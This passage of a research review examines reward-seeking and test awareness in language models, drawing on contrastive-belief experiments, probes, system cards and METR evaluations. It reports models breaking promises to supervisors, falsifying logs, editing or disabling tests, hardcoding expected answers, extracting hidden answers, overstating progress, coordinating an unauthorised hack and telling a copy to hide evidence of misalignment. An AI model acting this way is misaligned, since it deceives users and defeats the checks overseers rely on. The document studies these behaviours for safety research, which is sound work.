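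The preferences concerned harmless matters of style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension. If a model learns from the documents that the grader prefers comprehensions and then writes more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Similarly, in early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions.

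To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of each model and taught them opposite conflicts. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. The other learned that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the result as follows:

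grader gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where f is a feature of the code, G is the grader, D is the other party, and R is the share of answers that have the feature. Suppose that the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%. The grader gap is then 40 percentage points. If the documents had only drawn attention to comprehensions, both copies would have used them more and the gap would be zero. If the model followed users instead, the gap would be negative.

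A gap in percentage points has a drawback when a feature is very common or very rare. A model that already uses double quotes 97% of the time can't raise that by more than three points, however strongly it favours the grader. For comparisons across features, the researchers therefore used log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the two shares in the grader gap. For 70% and 30%, this gives 0.85 − (−0.85) = 1.7.

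### The trend across checkpoints

The experiment involved three features of style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned one model for every combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two opposite sets of beliefs. This produced 36 models per checkpoint, or 144 in all, which they ran on 14 coding tests.

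On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or the law. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping a promise, but weaker and less certain on coding tasks with moral dilemmas and on exercises in which the model worked as an agent.

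The flat gaps for other parties don't by themselves show that later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing the documents. If a model had always slightly favoured the grader and had no preference between users and the law, better recall would widen the grader gap and leave the gap between users and the law near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with the possibility that longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to remember the documents, and found that neither adequately accounted for the change.

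In early trials, the models could answer direct questions about the documents but often failed to use them in coding tasks. The researchers had to change the training to make the new beliefs easier to recall, partly by leaving out the ordinary text that others mix in. Even then, the models rarely recalled the documents in some environments. A small gap may therefore mean either that a model isn't trying to satisfy the grader or that it didn't recall what it had learned.

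### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers then applied the method to honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed their preferences. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
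|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high with one belief as with the other, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewards completion, it broke the promise at close to its original rate, so it may already have been acting on something like that belief. The checkpoints differed similarly on the test about falsifying logs.

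In one run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents, which were not in the prompt, that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests (small programs that check the code), that these would fail if it gave up honestly, and that it wanted to complete the task. It made the promise and broke it without telling the user. The model had combined what it learned from the documents with what it could infer about the current task, and acted on the result.

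### Testing the method on known cases

This kind of measurement needs checking on models whose motives the researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, favoured the grader over the user by 81 points. But on three other tests, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader, and partly to the training, which worked less well for this version than for the other two.

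They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. The figures below are averages over the three parties set against the grader, for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Grader gap before this training | Grader gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

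Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b took to reward hacking more strongly than Kimi did.

This is evidence against the narrow-rules hypothesis, at least for gpt-oss-120b. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a learned rule such as "when a task is hard, edit the test file" would not explain why the model changed how it builds lists. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to any information about what a grader rewards, including facts it learned later and in a different way.

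### Knowledge that pays

The reward and narrow-rules hypotheses differ most over knowledge that training never rewarded a model for using. The researchers had invented the preferences in the documents, so training had never rewarded a model for using them. The late o3 checkpoint used these preferences more than the early one did, as the reward hypothesis predicts, but only when they concerned the grader.

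A grader's criteria affect the score on every training task. If a few kinds of need are much more common than the rest, the need to consider these criteria is the most common. A habit of considering them therefore helps in every domain, and reinforcement learning has many opportunities to strengthen it. A European law about loops did not raise o3's scores in training. Telling real transcripts from tests probably raised them little, and o3 did not get significantly better at it.

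So there is good evidence that o3 integrated one useful kind of knowledge more as training went on, but these results show no sign of a general rise. A general rise may still have taken place, because nobody tested whether the late checkpoint was also more likely to think of clock changes when repairing a payment system. The flat gaps are also ambiguous, because a model can recall exactly what the leadership wants and disregard it, as o3 did when it broke its promise. That reflects its priorities rather than its ability to connect what it knows.

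The evidence also covers only one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. According to the selection argument, integration should be greatest on long tasks. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that complex environments make it harder for models to recall the documents, so the method may work worst on those tasks.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models from every stage of training. Heidari and colleagues compared four: the base model after pretraining, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains a model to favour the better of two example answers), and the final "Think" version after reinforcement learning.

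They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one suggested the model was talking to a real user and the other suggested it was talking to an evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the paired prompts gave a direction that separates tests from real use. This direction already separated the two to some extent in the base models, and did so significantly better after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers also compared the direction across training stages, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. It hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning, with a similarity of at least 0.998 between any two of the later stages. The similarity between the base model and the later stages was only 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

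The researchers also had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models' answers stated any awareness of being tested. They used three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. For the 32B model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final version.

| Olmo 3 32B | Weak or ambiguous signs | Explicit awareness or strategic adaptation |
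|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.30% | 0.07% |
| After DPO | 3.70% | 0.13% |
| Final (Think) | 5.97% | 0.13% |

Nearly all of the increase came from answers that the judge rated weak or ambiguous. Clear cases fell from about 16 in 3,000 to about 4. The base model also answered directly, while the final version reasoned first and so had more chances to make a remark that the judge could count. In the 7B model, the total rose from 0.5% to 3.7% with supervised fine-tuning and was 3.2% at the end. These figures are a much weaker sign of growing awareness than the rise in o3.

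### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

Few comparisons between models vary only the amount of reinforcement learning, but comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 comes close. According to their documentation, the two models share a base model and the data for every later stage, and Olmo 3.1 differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute had found that Olmo 3.1's output stated awareness of being in a test nearly twice as often as Olmo 3's. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) looked for the source of this increase by running 444 adversarial prompts, mostly harmful requests, eight times each on checkpoints from throughout training.

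Stated awareness was negligible throughout pretraining, appearing in only about 1.2% of chains of thought at the last checkpoint. It was high during supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after DPO, and rose again during reinforcement learning. Over ten checkpoints in that stage, it grew by about half on average across five benchmarks, and at least doubled on the benchmark with the most realistic prompts.

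The training data explains the high rate during supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the example answers for this stage, and it mentioned the possibility of a test in 21% of its answers to a set of 6,735 safety prompts. Olmo learned to reproduce such answers, including the remarks about tests. To the extent that Olmo was copying a phrase, the rise is poor evidence that it understood its situation.

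The fall after DPO is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because 8% is lower than 21%. A commenter objected that DPO pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it should have made mentions of tests more common. If that is right, something else about the preferred answers must have reduced the mentions.

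The rise during reinforcement learning can't be explained from the data in the same way, because the model's answers from that stage are not public. The result agrees with the o3 study, in a different model and with the data held constant. But a thought such as "someone is testing me" is less informative when the prompt is a harmful request. Some remarks in the published transcripts express a suspicion that the user is joking or probing the AI's limits. That is a reasonable guess and requires no knowledge of how developers evaluate models.

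Bharadwaj and Kirk also checked whether the model refused the same question more often when its reasoning mentioned a test, to see if the awareness affected its behaviour. The difference in refusal rates seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is uncertain.

### Why the measurements disagree

A probe measures what a model represents, a judge rates what it writes, and a behavioural test records what it does. In Olmo 3 32B, the internal signal that a prompt was test-like settled after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's written remarks about being tested kept increasing. Heidari and colleagues also compared the two measures prompt by prompt in six models. Prompts that the probe scored as strongly test-like were hardly more likely to make the model mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the models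 it was no stronger than the correlation with a random direction.

They could still produce such remarks by changing the internal activity. Pushing it towards the "test" side raised the judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 3, by about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, by 0.7 for the final Olmo 3 7B, and by 0.2 for the final 32B version. The effect grew with training in the 7B model but was strongest at the base stage in the 32B model.

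These results are compatible because representing a fact, stating it and acting on it depend on different things. Distinguishing tests from ordinary use helps a model predict text, since an exam question and a casual chat continue differently. Pretraining can therefore teach a model the distinction without teaching it that it will be tested. Whether the model then writes about tests depends on what its later training imitates and rewards. Olmo may have copied its remarks about tests from DeepSeek-R1, and o3 may have learned to omit some of its own. Whether the model acts on the distinction depends on whether it has a reason to behave differently during tests.

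The contrastive method addresses part of this problem because researchers change a model's belief and observe what it does, without relying on its own explanation. Monitoring the model's internal activity during training can also catch reasoning that it never writes down.

### Grader awareness in Claude's training

Anthropic has done this kind of monitoring for several Claude models and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with each release. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) describes a tendency to reason about how outputs will be graded, with only modest effects on behaviour. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, a news article, adds that this reasoning appeared relatively early in training. In about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes that Anthropic sampled, the model's internal activity showed awareness of grading although neither the prompt nor the response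 mentioned it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review, argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests, and that reading the chain of thought misses unwritten reasoning. The 5% figure supports the second point.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that grader awareness increased during training, differed between kinds of coding environment, and was lower in deployment settings. A summary by Digital Applied (2026) reports unwritten awareness in about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments where cheating the grader was most likely to be possible, and describes 6% as actively exploitative. If those figures are right, the awareness was concentrated where it could be most useful, much as o3 thought about its evaluation only when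 that gave it a reason to answer differently.

Other cards report similar results in less detail. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, cites the card for Claude Opus 4.5, in which stated awareness of tests rose over training and reached about the same level as in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two models had different training procedures, so the rise is less likely to be an accident of one of them. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more stated awareness than in earlier models, again with modest effects on behaviour.

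The ability to recognise tests has also improved between releases. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. The o3 checkpoints showed no significant improvement on a similar task, so this gain may come from something other than reinforcement learning on capability tasks, such as newer pretraining data.

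Højmark and colleagues point out that awareness of a grader isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model may know how its work will be graded and still do what the user wants. But there is some evidence that this awareness affected Fable 5's behaviour. According to their account of the card, the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal pattern for the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Part of Fable 5's reward may therefore have come from taking the grader into account, although suppressing an internal pattern can also disrupt other abilities.

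## How deployed agents use what they know

The results for o3, Olmo 3 and Claude come from training runs and tests. After release, people give a model work that nobody scores, and a habit of thinking about graders might then fade or persist uselessly. At least one model that cheated heavily in tests seems to cheat far less in ordinary work.

### Cheating on long tasks

The research organisation METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested the model on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

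METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run with the same agent software. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

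| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated every time it tried them. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges some cheating in its system card.

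A model that extracts information from a hidden test suite may be integrating knowledge, by connecting what it knows about software testing with the fact that a program it can't see will score its work. METR observed a lot of situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment, which fits this explanation. But the model could also have learned a narrow rule from an exploit that worked on hundreds of training tasks, and we can't tell which is true from a cheating rate.

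The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that, in rare cases, the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search test, and obtained the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of OpenAI agents coordinated the hack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

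### The same model at work

By contrast, a programmer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 almost every day reports that Sol writes the requested code without hunting for hidden answers or changing tests to make them pass. Sol is so reluctant to touch existing tests that the programmer often has to prompt it to delete obsolete ones. Many of the sessions are discussions about program design, where there is no answer key to look up and other contributors and users would complain if the advice turned out badly.

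This account comes from one programmer, who monitors the model's actions and gives no count of tasks. The programmer also mentions lesser faults that reinforcement learning may have caused. Sol sometimes doesn't mention flaws in its work that it probably knows about, and it can spend too much effort on minor errors that are easy to verify. Still, if Sol always looked for a grader to satisfy, it would be nearly useless for this work, because it would keep searching for a scoring scheme that didn't exist.

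The programmer's explanation is that models behave differently when a task looks like a graded episode, with a clear goal, an automatic check and nobody to talk to. Training on such tasks makes Sol better at programming, and that skill carries over to ordinary conversation, while the pursuit of a score mostly doesn't. The work on o3 offers some support. The late o3 checkpoint reasoned a lot about graders when fixing bugs in a codebase, but hardly at all when given very simple programming problems or open questions about AI research.

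The programmer also tried an informal experiment with Claude models. In one version, the model proposed solutions, received a score for each and tried again, and it soon found ways to raise the score that missed the purpose of the task. In the other, the model was given the judge's criteria in words and asked to use its own judgment, and its solutions were much closer to what the programmer wanted. The result fits the explanation, but the two versions differed in more than how the task looked, because written criteria give a model more information about what someone wants than scores do.

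### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Reinforcement learning may produce two kinds of behaviour, which the programmer calls reflexes and flexible pursuit of reward. A reflex stays the same whatever the model learns about its situation, even when the context makes it pointless, while flexible pursuit changes as the model gets new evidence about what will score well.

Fable 5's verbal mannerisms, which many users find annoying, seem to be reflexes. They may come from a judge that scored the model's writing during training. If a user tells Fable that a phrase has the wrong effect, Fable can accurately explain why it doesn't work on that person, then use it again. A model that flexibly pursued the user's approval would drop the phrase. By contrast, an agent breaking into a test environment uses what it learns from a failed approach to choose another.

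The difference may come from how varied the training was. If a judge gives high scores to the same reassuring phrase in every conversation, a model can learn the phrase without learning the judge's criteria. A hidden test suite changes from task to task, so a model can't uncover it by responding the same way each time. The selection argument applies here on a small scale, because training would teach a model to use information about its grader only where a single trick isn't enough.

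A reflex is a narrow rule, like the context-bound habits that shard theory describes. Flexible pursuit requires a model to integrate what it knows, but perhaps only to get reward. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by changing only one relevant fact and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose the payment agent always checks for clock changes, and someone tells it that this table stores universal time, in which no hour repeats. If the agent understands this and still runs the check, it is checking by reflex. Now suppose the agent is working with the original table, and someone tells it that the grader will test only payments from June. An agent that pursues reward has no further reason to repair the autumn failures, while an agent that wants customers' payments to go through still does. A well-chosen change to the facts can therefore also show what the agent is using its knowledge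 for.

Changing one fact about a situation is rarely enough to distinguish a reflex from flexible pursuit of a goal. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, for example, o3's late checkpoint responded to the label on the hint but sometimes ignored a statement that nobody wanted it to follow the hint. A reflex can also depend on an abstract cue, such as "anything that looks like a score", and removing that cue would stop the reflex just as it would stop flexible pursuit. With more varied training, reflexes might respond to so much of the situation that they differed from flexible pursuit only in degree. The most informative facts are therefore ones that training could not have tied to the behaviour, such as the invented preferences that Højmark and colleagues taught their models.

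A model's beliefs about oversight are especially hard to change, because a model that is told nobody is watching may suspect a test. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests both giving a model new beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, and looking inside the model for the condition its behaviour depends on.

### What the dispute is about

A researcher who helped measure the grader gap in o3 rejected much of the programmer's account. The researcher argued that evidence from many models shows that they adapt to what they believe the grader will reward, and that heavy users regularly catch them gaming their tasks in ordinary coding. The programmer replied that they already agreed on the point about beliefs, and that the claim was only that such behaviour depends on context. The researcher thought this claim was far weaker than the original argument had suggested.

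They still disagree about how common the behaviour is in ordinary use and how much personal experience should count. They also classify everyday faults differently. For instance, some Claude Opus models overstate how much of a task they have finished. The programmer calls this a reflex because it continues even after the model agrees that the user wants the truth. Another participant sees the shortcuts that agents take for users as continuous with cheating in tests. Sol reportedly got around a website's defences against bots to fetch a list of children's comics, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

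Good behaviour at work might come from reinforcement learning. Developers could start a training episode in the middle of a real coding session and have another model score the result against a long list of criteria. Such a grader is hard to predict or exploit, so the easiest way to score well may be to do what a sensible user would want. With a simple automatic check, a model can guess what earns the reward and pursue it by any means. A model trained with both kinds of grader could learn both kinds of behaviour.

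The researcher believes that companies commonly use models as graders. If so, Sol may be good at software design because it was trained on design directly, rather than because skill spread from tasks with automatic checks. It would also mean that a model could flexibly pursue reward and still be helpful in daily use, since it might expect a grader to reward helpfulness. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment with realistic requests would show whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader also changes how it treats an ordinary user.

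Supervision could matter more than whether a task looks graded. Another user writes a few hundred tests, tells an agent to work until they all pass, and returns hours later to a report of success. In one example, the agent had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the program. The same user sees few such problems when giving frequent instructions. However, working until every test passes also gives the agent an obvious score. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need long, unsupervised tasks without a visible score and short, supervised tasks with one.

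### How often models think about graders in use

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give some of the few available figures for deployment. In a sample of recent internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, an automatic check followed by manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, the share was about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

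These rates can't be compared because they come from different models, and one counts conversations while the other counts single turns. If 0.03% of turns contained metagaming and those turns were scattered at random, about 0.6% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one. If they were concentrated in a few conversations, the share would be lower.

Both rates are much lower than the 58.3% that the released o3 reached on the impossible coding task, but researchers designed that task to put the model under pressure. The rates also leave out cases that the automatic check missed and anything a model represented without writing it down. The unwritten part can be large. In one 49-billion-parameter model that Heidari and colleagues studied, only 0.17% of answers to an honesty test showed any sign of awareness of being tested, although a probe could distinguish test prompts from real requests.

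The deployment figures are from March 2026, before METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can't show how often Sol thinks about graders in deployment. They suggest that written metagaming was rare in ordinary use of the models sampled. Even a rare habit could matter if a model's good behaviour depended on it. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's example, a model working for a customer with sensitive data might infer that nobody is keeping logs and then behave worse.

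### Knowledge that agents leave unused

In all the confirmed cases of metagaming in deployment, the models considered feedback or oversight but showed no sign of recognising that they were deployed and doing real work. They may not have been able to tell this from every conversation, but the cases are poor evidence that these models had an accurate picture of their circumstances.

A more serious failure reportedly occurred in one of the hacking incidents of 2026. A Claude agent convinced itself that it was in a simulation and kept believing this after it found evidence to the contrary. It knew that developers test AI systems like it in simulated environments, but it didn't give enough weight to the evidence about its actual environment. Because the agent failed to combine the two, its general knowledge about AI testing made its decision worse.

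Long sessions seem to make such failures more common. One user who runs agents unattended on very large tasks finds that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to cut corners and oversell its results after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Another user spent hours trying to repair the boot sector of an old hard drive with Claude Sonnet 5, and the model behaved more strangely as it kept failing. These are anecdotes, but they agree with Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident over the course of long software tasks, even though they had gained evidence about their chances of success.

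Failures to use information also appear in shorter jobs. In an informal comparison, a user asked Sol and Claude Opus 5 to research a topic thoroughly before building a program, and to keep reviewing their work. Sol built something first, ran a few searches afterwards, and reported that it was done in about 30 minutes, while Opus 5 took 90 minutes and produced a better program. The instruction was in Sol's prompt throughout, so following it didn't require recalling anything from training.

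It is often unclear whether a model failed to connect two things it knew, or connected them but chose to act otherwise. If the payment agent reports that the repair is complete without having tested it on the October night when the clocks change, it may not have thought of the clock change, or it may have learned that confident reports score well. Asking it afterwards what it left untested would help a little. If it immediately mentions the clock change, it could recall the fact, but we still wouldn't know why the fact didn't affect what it did.

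### Which cases become public

Public reports give a distorted picture of how often agents integrate what they know, because a break-in is more likely to be reported than a forgotten detail. Suppose that in 100 of a million sessions, an agent combines several facts to break into a system it should have left alone, and in 50,000, an agent fails to use something it knows. If 90 of the break-ins and 50 of the lapses become public, readers will hear of more break-ins than lapses, although the lapses were 500 times as common.

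Routine failures are also harder to recognise. Investigators can often trace the knowledge an agent used to break into a system, but when an agent fails to use its knowledge, its record shows only an ordinary mistake. A company that finds duplicate charges in its payments table will probably log a software bug. To count it as a failure of integration, someone would have to show that the model had knowledge of the repeated hour and of its own limited memory, and few companies have reason to check.

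Some misconduct also escapes notice. METR knows about certain incidents involving Sol only because OpenAI found them while monitoring its own internal use of the model and shared them. These incidents included attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

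Personal experience is also biased. People keep paying for a model that helps them and give it the work it does well, so satisfied users see an unusually favourable selection of its behaviour. Many also use products whose safeguards can stop a dangerous attempt early. The programmer who almost never sees Sol cheat also almost never runs into these safeguards, so they are unlikely to be hiding many attempts in that programmer's work. Other people, however, say they run into the safeguards constantly.

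How companies respond to the incidents they catch will affect what outsiders can observe later. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that developers may turn the misbehaviour they detect into new tests and then improve their models against those tests. This could favour a model that accounts for monitoring and misbehaves only where it expects nobody to notice. METR finds it reassuring that Sol's faults were fairly obvious, since this suggests OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies. It says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.
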